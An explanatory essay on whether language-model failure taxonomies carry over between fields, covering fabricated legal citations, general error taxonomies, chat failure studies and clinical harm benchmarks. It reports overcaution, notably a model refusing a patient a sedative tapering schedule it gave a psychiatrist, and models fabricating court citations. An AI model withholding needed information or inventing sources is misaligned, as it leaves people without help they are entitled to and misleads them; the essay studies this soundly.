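# Do language model failure categories transfer between fields of use, or must each field build its own?

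## What is a failure category, and what would it mean for one to transfer?

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who evaluate LLMs usually sort the models' mistakes into named groups such as fabricated citation, omitted warning or misread instruction. A *failure event* is one mistake in one output. A *failure category* is a named group of failure events with a definition of what belongs in it, and a *failure taxonomy* is an organised set of these categories. Evaluators use taxonomies to count errors and compare models, and engineers use the counts to decide what to fix first.

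Doctors, lawyers, security teams and intelligence analysts now use the same few models for very different tasks. Each of their fields is a *domain*, with its own tasks, sources, users and standards for a good answer. An evaluator new to a domain can borrow a taxonomy built for general chat or build a new one from the errors found there. Borrowing takes much less work, but whether it is safe depends on what the evaluator hopes to carry over and on what the taxonomy sorts errors by.

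### One error, three descriptions

On 3 September 2026 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals struck out a Deutsche Bank trustee's brief in a foreclosure case because four of the cases it cited did not exist. A lawyer had used Google's AI search tool to look for legal authorities and never checked the results, according to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*.

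The error is a *fabrication* by form, because the text cites sources that do not exist. Its cause might be missing knowledge, in which a model with no suitable case to offer produced a plausible name instead, though the brief alone could not confirm that. As a consequence, a client lost its brief and the matter went to the Office of Disciplinary Counsel. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also records the event by consequence. Its entry, *Incident 1682*, lists the parties the event allegedly harmed, including the court, legal clients and "judicial integrity".

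*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a published paper on urinary-diversion surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. This error has the same form as the one in the foreclosure brief, but the consequences have little in common, since the person at risk here is a patient whose surgeon relies on evidence that nobody gathered.

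Even within law, the form of an error does not determine its consequences. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, also dealt with briefs that cited invented cases, and it suspended two lawyers from practice before it for six months. The penalty was this severe because the lawyers had repeatedly made false statements about where the errors came from. The court expressly did not punish them for using AI. It did sort the errors by form, into fabrications and "inaccuracies", which include *misgrounding*, or citing a real source for a claim that the source does not support.

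*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) generalises the point to *hallucination*, the usual umbrella term for fluent but unsupported output. Hallucination taxonomies classify a text by its relation to some reference, so a fabrication that the reader spots and ignores gets the same label as one that the reader acts on, even though harm depends on how the reader responds.

The cause of an error is even harder to identify from the output alone. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which each question had one correct answer and one distractor. The researchers also asked each model separately, without reference material, for the facts needed to choose between the two. For one version of Claude, 61% of the wrong choices came on questions where the model had correctly given both facts. Complete ignorance of these facts accounted for at most 5.5% of errors.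 These results show that ignorance is a poor default explanation for a false statement. The figures may not carry over to citations, though, because choosing between two given answers is different from inventing a court case.

*KLEAR* (2026), whose taxonomy sorts by cause from the start, attributes 3,422 of 5,808 wrong benchmark answers to knowledge failures and only 1,736 to failures to apply knowledge. This need not conflict with the probe result, because *KLEAR* counts a fact recalled wrongly as a knowledge failure, while the probes test whether the model can supply the fact when asked for it alone. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses another criterion, under which a model has access to knowledge if some rewording of the question or change of settings brings out the right answer. A category called "missing knowledge" could contain quite different failures under each of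 these procedures.

Two taxonomies can look incompatible because they sort failures by different criteria. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) contrasts two surveys of hallucination. Ji and colleagues separate statements that contradict the source material from fabrications that nobody can verify. Zhang and colleagues sort by cause, into factual gaps, outdated knowledge and reasoning failures. An invented drug interaction could be an unverifiable fabrication in the first scheme and a factual gap in the second, so comparing only the category names would miss that both can cover the same error.

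Some lists classify failures by more than one principle. The medical taxonomy in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes both "evidence fabrication", which describes an error's form, and "treatment error", which describes its clinical content. An answer that invents a guideline to recommend the wrong operation belongs under both. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reduces this problem by classifying each failure twice, first by the type of reasoning involved and then by whether the failure is fundamental to the models, specific to an application, or an instability under small changes of wording. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a general-purpose project, groups errors by the skill the model failed to show.

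### Errors and hazards

Other taxonomies list hazards, the kinds of content that a system should not produce, such as instructions for building weapons. Developers use these lists to build *guardrails*, classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. An error taxonomy instead covers answers that are wrong or otherwise poor responses to the question. Either problem can occur without the other. A correct recipe for a nerve agent is hazardous but contains no error. If a courteous reply to a patient gives the wrong dose, it contains an error that a guardrail for weapons or hate speech is not designed to flag.

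Errors and hazards get mixed up in practice. *LAAF* (2026) gathers five recurring types from studies of hallucination, ranging from factual contradiction to "ethical violation", meaning the breach of a stated norm. A text can breach a norm even if every sentence in it is true. (*LAAF* gives no overall frequencies for the five types, citing incompatible definitions, prompts and domains in the underlying studies.) The difference matters for any move between domains because evaluators judge an error against the facts or the standards of the work, and a hazard against a policy. For example, a toxicologist who asks for lethal doses needs accurate figures, but a policy for the general public may forbid providing them.

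### Events, categories, modes and interventions

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish four levels that error analysis tends to run together:

1. Failure events are the single errors, such as the citation of the nonexistent *Abadie v. District of Columbia* in the Deutsche Bank brief.
2. Empirical categories are the labels that researchers choose in order to group events.
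3. Latent failure modes are the underlying clusters that the labels are meant to approximate, that is, whatever it is that makes some errors belong together regardless of how anyone labels them.
4. Interventions are the things engineers add to remove errors: a Python interpreter for sums, a retrieval system for facts, a decoder that permits only output in a valid format.

Evaluators can directly observe only events, which appear in outputs, and categories, which appear in labelled datasets. The evidence for a latent mode is indirect, such as several categories of error shrinking together after a single fix. An interpreter is visible as a piece of software, but identifying the failures it removes requires running the system with and without it. Arbuzov and colleagues treat the categories as a "noisy proxy" for the modes and concede that the size of the gap between the two is unknown.

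Some of the noise comes from the choice of how finely to divide failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari that sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, into five categories. Sixty-six were entirely invented, 27 were references with some details corrupted, and the other seven fell into three small categories. All 100 also showed secondary features beyond their main category. The citations alone don't determine whether "fabricated citation" is one category or five. Similarly, *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect, added two of its nine categories during annotation and calls the boundary between one of these and an older, overlapping category "a modelling choice".

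The names two fields give their failures are therefore weak evidence of whether the failure modes are the same. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, a Python interpreter can remove the calculation component of errors such as those in unit conversion and date arithmetic. A medical taxonomy and a legal one would probably use different names for a miscalculated dose and a miscounted filing deadline, but the same tool might prevent both.

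Arbuzov and colleagues also doubt that "domain" is the right unit. Their unit is a *deployment patch*, which fixes the task inputs, formats, users, knowledge source, acceptance standard, policy constraints, workflow length and time period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several, so a taxonomy could fail to transfer even within law. They argue that no finite set of fixes can cover every failure in an unbounded domain, but that a fixed patch may have a small catalogue of recurring failures. The first claim concerns the worst case and assumes that new failures that no earlier fix covers never stop appearing. It still allows a *domain-general core*, a set of categories that recur with the same meaning in every domain and cover most errors but miss a long tail. The second claim also rests on a modelling assumption, since nobody has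 measured the size of any patch's catalogue.

### Five things that could transfer

Something *transfers* if it was built in one domain and stays useful in another. With failure categories, five different things could transfer, and each has a test that could show it does not.

- The names: the category keeps its definition and still has members. This fails if people who sort a fair sample of the new domain's errors leave the borrowed categories empty or have to put a large share of the errors under "other".
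- The labelling: raters can apply the definitions consistently. This fails if qualified raters agree with one another clearly less in the new domain than they did in the old one.
- The detection tools: a classifier, or an *LLM judge* (a language model that grades another model's output), still finds the category's members. This fails if the tool misses or wrongly flags far more outputs than it did at home, with domain experts' labels as the reference.
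- The rates: a model commits the failure about as often. This fails if the same model's error rate on a fair sample of the new domain's tasks is well above or below its rate in the old one.
- The scores as predictors: results on an *evaluation suite*, a set of test tasks with a scoring method, forecast performance in the domain. This fails if models that score high on the suite do no better at the domain's real work than models that score low.

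Success on one test implies little about the others. The name "fabricated citation" can easily be used in both surgery and foreclosure, but a detector built for one may not work in the other. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* relies on checking web addresses, which works because an invented reference comes with a dead or invalid link. The Ninth Circuit found an invented case cited as "28 F.4th 742", which is a volume and page number in a law report and contains no link to check. A tool that looked up the volume and page would solve this problem but would still pass every real case that a lawyer had cited for the wrong proposition, a gap that ComplexDiscovery also points out.

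Error rates can also fail to transfer when the ranking of models does. If every model makes twice as many errors in law as in general chat, a buyer who only wants the best model can still use the general scores to choose it. Conversely, the average error rate may be the same in both domains while the ranking changes.

### Measuring overlap and agreement

Two statistics do much of the work in comparisons of taxonomies. The first, Jaccard overlap, compares two sets *A* and *B*, for example the categories of two taxonomies. It divides the number of items the sets share by the number of distinct items in both together:

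$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). If two taxonomies have six categories each and three match, including "fabricated citation", they hold nine distinct categories between them, so the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. If the second research team then splits "fabricated citation" into five, as Ansari did, and none of the five counts as a match, its list grows to ten and the matches drop to two. The overlap falls to 2/14, or 0.14, even though no model has behaved differently. The score also depends on an earlier, often debatable judgement about which categories mean the same thing.

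The second statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement that chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level.

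Suppose two raters label 100 failures as either "factual error" or "other". Each calls 90 of them factual errors, and they agree on 84 of the 100. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both say "factual error" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "other" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each rater had instead used the two labels equally often, $p_e$ would be 0.50, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

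This happens with real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 84.2%, but kappa was 0.042 because the evaluators labelled nearly every trial "individual". Zec and colleagues consider such low kappas misleading and recommend Gwet's AC1, which was 0.881. But AC1 overstates the agreement that matters if the rare label is the important one. In the worked example, each rater labelled ten failures "other", and only two failures were in both sets. If "other" were "omitted warning", a hospital would want to know that the raters mostly disagreed about which outputs had omitted one.

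Kappa can drop from one domain to another even if the raters are just as good, simply because the mix of errors has changed. Kappa also assumes that every failure gets exactly one label. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), more than one category applied to about half of all failures, so even careful raters could choose different but defensible labels for the same failure. Comparing labelling across domains therefore requires the raw table of which rater chose which label, alongside kappa.

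## What do taxonomies built for general use contain?

Most general taxonomies draw their failures from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* comes from researchers at IBM, Stanford and MIT, who knew of no earlier general taxonomy of LLM errors. Their procedure, ErrorMap, sorts large numbers of wrong answers into categories. They ran it on benchmarks for general reasoning, medicine, tables, code and the use of software tools to produce their taxonomy, ErrorAtlas.

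### From wrong answers to categories

A language model carries out both stages of ErrorMap. In the first, it analyses one wrong answer at a time. It receives the question, a reference answer if one exists, and up to three answers from other models that the benchmark marked correct. It uses these to list what a good answer needs, then checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting evidence, and identifies the first major error. It then writes a short summary and a free-form label.

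In one of the team's examples, the question was what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. The reference answer listed the active ingredient, tolcapone, and 13 inactive ones, including lactose. GPT-4o named tolcapone, explained what it does and warned of liver damage. The analyst model labelled this "Omission of Required Ingredient List". Someone who must avoid lactose would agree that the answer failed, but many other people would probably have preferred GPT-4o's explanation.

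The team labeled each failure by its first major error because a solution that goes wrong early usually stays wrong. Each failure therefore gets exactly one label, even if the answer has several faults.

Only the labels go on to the second stage. The model reads a batch of up to 500 labels, with a count for each, and drafts categories with short definitions. It revises the draft as further batches arrive and then reviews the whole list. In a separate pass, it assigns each label to the best-fitting category. ErrorMap can then repeat the process inside each category to produce sub-categories, down to three levels. The model doing the grouping does not receive the original question or answer, so the categories can reflect that an error was medical only if the label mentions it.

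The labels changed somewhat when the team reworded the first-stage prompt. When it compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, 25 pairs named different errors. The rest differed mainly in how much detail they gave.

### The 17 categories

For ErrorAtlas, the team sampled about 10% of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, or roughly 7,000 failures. The models include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which are now well behind the frontier. ErrorMap sorted nearly all the failures into 17 top-level categories:

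| Category | What it covers | Prevalence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Leaves out content the task calls for | 15.56 |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstands what the task asks | 11.5 |
| Logical reasoning error | Draws a wrong inference | 9.09 |
| Incorrect identification | Mislabels an object, concept or entity | 8.98 |
| Computation error | Gets a calculation wrong | 8.45 |
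| Output formatting error | Breaks a rule about structure or format | 7.7 |
| Irrelevant or extraneous content | Adds material nobody asked for | 7.06 |
| Factual error | Gives false or fabricated information | 5.72 |
| Incomplete reasoning | Skips a needed step or justification | 5.03 |
| Counting or enumeration error | Counts cases twice or misses some | 4.65 |
| Answer selection error | Picks the wrong option | 4.39 |
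| Naming or symbol error | Uses a wrong function or variable name | 3.16 |
| Tool or API usage error | Calls the wrong tool, or none | 2.83 |
| Unit conversion error | Converts between units wrongly | 1.82 |
| Inappropriate refusal | Declines without good reason | 1.39 |
| False positive detection | Flags a mistake that does not exist | 1.02 |
| Error detection failure | Overlooks a mistake that does exist | 0.7 |

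These percentages come from the appendix of *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* and conflict with the ranking in its main text, which puts logical reasoning errors first and missing required elements second. In both rankings, the least common categories are false positive detection and error detection failure.

The researchers do not explain the conflict, but the appendix figure of 9.09% may be an average across datasets, in which a small dataset counts as much as a large one. Three difficult question sets (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH) together account for 947 logical reasoning errors. If those errors belong to the same sample of 7,000, they alone make up over 13% of it, so 9.09% cannot be a plain share of all failures.

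Missing required elements are near the top of both rankings, but the team found hardly any discussion of them in earlier taxonomies outside work on retrieval. Researchers have paid far more attention to reasoning errors and hallucination. One reason may be that graders can spot an omission only if they know what should have been there.

The category is also very broad. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three orderings of the solution to an equation but gave only one in its final answer. Another sub-category covers failing to repeat the prompt word for word. Leaving a warning out of clinical advice would presumably belong in the same category as these failures, although it matters far more than failing to repeat a prompt.

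The mix of errors depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In the three difficult question sets, logical reasoning errors make up 35% of failures and missing elements only 8%. Of the 35 datasets, eight are medical and 14 test function calling, in which a model must issue correctly formatted commands to software. None is devoted to law, cybersecurity or intelligence analysis.

### A rule against domain names

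The prompts for drafting, revising and reviewing the categories all require a category's name to reflect "core capabilities, not domain-specific contexts". Their example is to use "Factual Error" instead of "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge".

ErrorAtlas's categories are therefore general partly because the prompts required them to be. Even if the medical datasets had been full of anatomical mistakes, a model that obeyed the rule could not have created a category for them. "Factual Error" also appears, with a definition, in the prompts' sample output, so its presence in the final list is weak evidence that the data warranted it. The prompts also cap the number of categories at 25. Arbuzov and colleagues class all 17 as empirical categories, not latent failure modes.

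Running ErrorMap again without the rule would directly test whether the categories then split by domain. The team reran it twice but varied other things. One rerun used a reworded prompt and a larger sample, and its categories largely matched the originals (88% precision and 88% recall). The other used a smaller model and half the original sampling rate. It recovered eight of the ten most common categories but had no counterpart for eight of the full 17, including factual error and inappropriate refusal.

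Some domain content reappeared despite the rule. The first rerun produced "Domain Knowledge Misapplication", which has no match in the original list. ErrorAtlas itself has "Legal/Regulatory Rule Misapplication" two levels below logical reasoning error. This suggests some errors are hard to describe well without mentioning the domain.

The team wanted a stable, general list so that they could compare models with one another and over time. If evaluators derived new categories for every model, they could not easily tell whether a new version made fewer computation errors than the old one. Using the fixed categories, the team found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation and incomplete-reasoning errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. Shared names also make differences between domains visible. When the team ran ErrorMap on MMLU-Pro alone, health questions produced a disproportionate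 number of factual errors, even more than history questions.

The researchers recommend deriving a new taxonomy to analyse a particular use, and they warn that ErrorAtlas may represent some domains poorly. Their naming rule suits their purpose, but it makes the category names apply across domains by design, so the list is not evidence that different domains share a core set of failures.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) is a general list drawn from published research, and it differs considerably from ErrorAtlas. It describes 15 failure modes of working LLM applications but does not measure how common each one is. Both lists include false statements, faulty tool calls and neglected task constraints. Only Vinay has separate categories for lost context, ambiguous prompts, conflicting instructions and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take control of the model.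 Only ErrorAtlas has one for refusals. Vinay also counts "domain mismatch", or failure in an unfamiliar domain, as a failure mode, whereas ErrorMap instructs the model to leave the domain out.

### Failures in ordinary chat

Ordinary conversations come without reference answers, so researchers need another way to decide what counts as a failure. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) relied on the users. For two weeks, 26 students at one US university used ChatGPT as they normally would and submitted conversations through a browser extension, with notes on what they had wanted and how it went. Two of the researchers then coded the 194 usable conversations, which came from 25 students. They counted a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that the goal had not been met.

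They found 45 failures, or 23%:

- 15 misinterpretations, in which ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant
- 11 cases of dissatisfaction with no identifiable cause
- 10 conversations that never reached a usable result despite repeated attempts
- 7 factual errors or hallucinations
- 1 refusal or capability limit
- 1 failure to provide adequate sources

The students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails students in general. These figures probably undercount factual errors, because an error counted only if a student noticed it. Errors that students noticed did not always lower their ratings much. One student who sent 16 follow-up messages rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that ChatGPT had been wrong about 10% of the time.

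Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had trained annotators, rather than the users, judge 400 real conversations from 2023. Each conversation had two questions and two answers, and the annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). The rate was 60% for maths problems and for questions about dates and times, 36% for medicine and health, 28% for finance and 17% for professional emails. Six of the 24 topics had no hallucinations.

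The differences between topics are much less certain than the overall rate. A topic has about 17 conversations, or 33 answers, on average, and Ren and colleagues don't report the number for each topic. If a topic had ten answers and a true hallucination rate of 25%, all ten would be free of hallucinations about 6% of the time. With 24 topics, one or two such chance results would be unsurprising.

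The topic names can also mislead, because GPT-4o chose them from lists of keywords. One topic with no hallucinations is "Philosophy, Definitions & Legal Concepts", but its keywords include "meaning", "life" and "twins", so the result isn't evidence that models are reliable on law.

Other features of the study limit how far its rates apply today. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and the researchers left out topics that mainly involved stories or code. Agreement among the three annotators was moderate (0.591 on Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters), and one annotator labelled the second half of the conversations alone. In *MonitrLLM*, by contrast, maths was among the more reliable uses, and about 12% of 16 conversations failed. The two studies differ in their models, users and definitions of failure, so the cause of the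 contrast is unclear.

The definition of hallucination is also unusually broad. Of the 251 hallucinations, 85 were "input-conflicting", meaning the answer did not fit the request. For example, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug instead. Ren and colleagues count this as a hallucination. In ErrorAtlas it would probably be a specification misinterpretation, and a safety team might consider it the right response.

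A much larger study, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), suggests that failure rates have fallen since 2023 while the types of failure have changed less. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The model found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. When they gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the mix of failure types stayed similar.

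These labels should be read with some caution. The most common type is "the walkaway", in which the user stops replying before the problem is solved. Satisfied users also stop replying, and a transcript may not show whether a user gave up or was satisfied.

### What benchmark-derived lists catch and miss

Of the failures that chat users notice, ErrorAtlas covers misread intent best. Specification misinterpretation is among its most common categories, and misinterpretation was the most common failure in *MonitrLLM*. Potts and Sudhof also found that "the silent mismatch", their term for a plausible answer to the wrong question, was one of the three most frequent types.

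Misread intent is harder to detect in chat than on a benchmark, though, because a chat user may never state the purpose of a request, while a benchmark's task and scoring method establish what each question means. The user's reaction doesn't help much either. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' next messages in 107 ChatGPT conversations and checked the results against the users' own reports. Their best methods scored about 33% on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8% and perfect detection scores 100%.

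ErrorAtlas has a category for needless refusal, but its low prevalence (1.39%) is little evidence of how common the problem is in chat. One of the category's sub-categories is the opposite error, failing to refuse a forbidden request, while wrongly triggered content filters are classed as false positive detection. The chat studies add little. The single case in *MonitrLLM* involved a student who wanted a solution within Google Docs that ChatGPT could not provide, and Potts and Sudhof excluded conversations that began with an immediate refusal.

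Refusals matter to users even if they are rare. Participants in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found refusals less satisfying than hallucinations. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were common. Satisfaction is a poor guide to harm, though, since a user may be happy with a false answer.

Lost context is the clearest gap. Ten of the 16 chatbot users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) mentioned it, more than mentioned any other breakdown. They described long conversations in which the chatbot drifted from the original goal.

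*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) took complete instructions from ordinary benchmarks and revealed them to models piece by piece over several messages. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, and some of the loss appeared with only two messages. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models do worse in this setting. Its training method brought small open models up to 92–100% of their single-message performance, so the weakness appears to be at least partly fixable.

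ErrorAtlas draws on four datasets with multi-turn conversations. If a model forgot an earlier instruction in one of them, the failure would probably count as a missing element or a tool error, so an engineer reading the list of categories would not learn that memory was the problem.

The 11 unexplained cases in *MonitrLLM*, about a quarter of its failures, are even harder to categorise. One student called ChatGPT's suggestions "really generic", and another complained that some writing "still sounded very AI". ErrorMap analyses only answers that a benchmark has marked as failures, so it would usually miss text that is correct but bland.

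## Which failures matter in medicine, and do general categories capture them?

Clinical researchers usually sort a model's mistakes into *omissions*, which leave out something the patient needed, and *commissions*, which state or recommend something wrong. They usually also grade each mistake by how badly it could hurt the patient. ErrorAtlas puts omissions of every severity under "missing required element".

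### Why clinicians sort by harm

Medicine had ways to assess harm before language models existed. Expert panels use the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to rate whether the expected benefit of a medical action outweighs its expected harm, and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes definitions of harm severity. Both focus on what happens to the patient, which may not be clear from the wording of a model's answer.

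*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that correctly describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction. A patient could check a false statement, but every sentence in this reply is true, so the patient has no reason to look for the missing warning.

Severity matters because counting mistakes gives them all the same weight. A model that omits ten pieces of lifestyle advice would score worse than one whose only mistake is failing to send a patient with a suspected heart attack to hospital.

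### Severe harm in specialist consultations

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent to specialists about real patients. They revised it heavily in 2026, and the figures below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise. The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, with details altered to keep the patients anonymous. Each case also has ten variants that change the presentation but should not change the advice, for 1,100 tasks in all.

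To establish what a good answer contains, the team asked eight models for appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9.

The ratings determine both the type of error and its severity. Failing to recommend an action rated 7 or higher is an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is a commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is unclear, so neither recommending the action nor leaving it out counts as harmful. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe harm, 2 and 8 moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

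In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

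Severe harm occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. A baseline that recommended nothing caused severe harm in 37%, so even the worst model was safer than no advice. Because this baseline can't make a commission error, an evaluation that counted only wrong recommendations would have given it a perfect score.

Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors, and their share was higher among weaker models. However, part of this imbalance comes from the set of rated actions. In the 2025 version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but also 63.9% of those made by a baseline that chose actions at random. The share also depends on severity, since omissions were only about half of all harmful errors in that version when mild and moderate ones were included.

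The grading is also strict. The automated grader often marks an action as omitted when an answer only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a consultation to cover. An omission does the most harm when the reader treats the answer as complete. Wu and colleagues accept this and describe their rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as estimates of how often patients come to harm.

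General benchmarks only partly predicted these results. In the 2025 version, which covered 31 models, the overall safety score correlated at 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and at 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. Each correlation accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety scores between models. No general benchmark correlated significantly with completeness, the measure closest to omission. The current version no longer reports these correlations, so it is unclear whether they hold for newer models.

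### How the task shapes the mistake

Omissions are not the main failure in every area of medicine. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, through six stages of care. It gave 30 models only the evidence available at each stage and graded their answers against a total of 17,688 patient-specific criteria.

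Their taxonomy has six classes. A model can omit a decision, a piece of evidence or an assessment of the patient's current state, or it can get any of these wrong. For decisions, the balance between the two changed sharply from stage to stage:

| Stage of care | Decisions omitted (%) | Decisions wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Work-up (tests before diagnosis and treatment) | 33.4 | 0.3 |
| Diagnosis | 11.3 | 15.4 |
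| Staging (how far the cancer has spread) | 3.1 | 48.2 |
| Treatment | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Side effects of treatment | 16.6 | 7.1 |
| Follow-up | 30.4 | 1.0 |

During work-up, models usually proposed scans and a biopsy but often omitted hepatitis B screening or baseline hearing and dental checks. In staging, they almost always gave an answer but misidentified which structures the tumour had invaded or misapplied the rules for combining findings into a stage.

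The form of the task probably explains much of this difference. Staging requires a fixed set of values, so a model that fills in every one omits little, even if many are wrong. Work-up requires an open-ended list, so a model that lists only a few sensible tests makes no wrong decisions but may omit necessary ones. The percentages pool all 30 models, some of them small. Staging was by far the bigger problem for GPT-5.1, a stronger model, which got 29.4% of staging decisions wrong but omitted only 1.9% of work-up decisions.

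The wording of the request also affected decision quality. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their standard question with a broad, open-ended one, scores fell in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. A detailed checklist raised scores in 28 models, by a median of 2.2 points, but it also led 28 models to make more claims that the patient records did not support. The records and grading criteria stayed the same, so some of the omissions reflect the question's unclear scope rather than missing medical knowledge.

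### Not knowing and not telling

An omission can also be deliberate, at least in the sense that the model gives the same information to someone else. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 clinical scenarios, many written in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply left of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop abruptly, and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get a short-term prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, it gave a schedule.

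Gringras scored omission harm from 0 to 4 and commission harm from 0 to 3. Model averages ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 for omission and from 0.09 to 0.61 for commission. These averages are not directly comparable because the scales have different lengths and definitions. As a rough comparison, Mistral Large averaged about a fifth of the maximum on both scales, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about a fifth for omission and a twentieth for commission. The gap between the two harms is therefore clear for some models and nearly absent for others.

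Gringras registered the hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. But 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot run that the registered plan had excluded. With the registered method, omission harm was significantly above the chosen threshold in five of the six models. Gringras also wrote the scenarios to put safety training in conflict with clinical need and kept only those that had triggered caution in at least four models during the pilots, so the averages do not apply to ordinary medical questions.

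The amount of omission also depended heavily on the scoring. The main scores came from Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol by Gringras, a physician. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, used a simpler rubric and found no omission harm in 477 of the 551 responses where Claude had found some. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as with each other, or better. Gringras blames the simpler rubric, because it gives a low harm score to any refusal that directs the user to practical help. Physicians may instead disagree with the stricter protocol's treatment of such refusals as harmful. The benchmark's reference answer for the alprazolam case also treats a ten-day schedule as an incomplete emergency measure.

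Comparing models' answers to patients and doctors separates two causes of failure that a single label would merge. Llama 4 did badly with both, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge. Claude did better with doctors, by 0.65 points when it scored the answers itself but only 0.06 when Gemini scored them, so the evidence that it withheld information from patients is weaker. The distinction affects the remedy, since better medical training might help a model that doesn't know the answer but would do little for one that declines to give it.

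### Borrowing from human diagnostic error

Medicine also has categories for how doctors reach wrong diagnoses. Pat Croskerry, who studies clinical reasoning, describes biases such as *anchoring* (fixating on a first impression despite contrary evidence), *premature closure* (accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly) and *search satisficing* (stopping the search after finding one plausible explanation). Unlike omission and commission, these categories sort errors by cause.

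Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, applied an adapted version to language models. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, each in three rounds. A model had to request test results one at a time and decide when it had enough to offer a diagnosis and treatment plan. For the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for Croskerry's biases and for other reasoning errors, such as invented findings or contradictions.

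The study found an error in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%). Search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common types, and invented findings were rare. Yet across all the models, only 41.6% of diagnoses in the final round were fully correct. The error categories applied to few evaluations even though incomplete or wrong answers were common.

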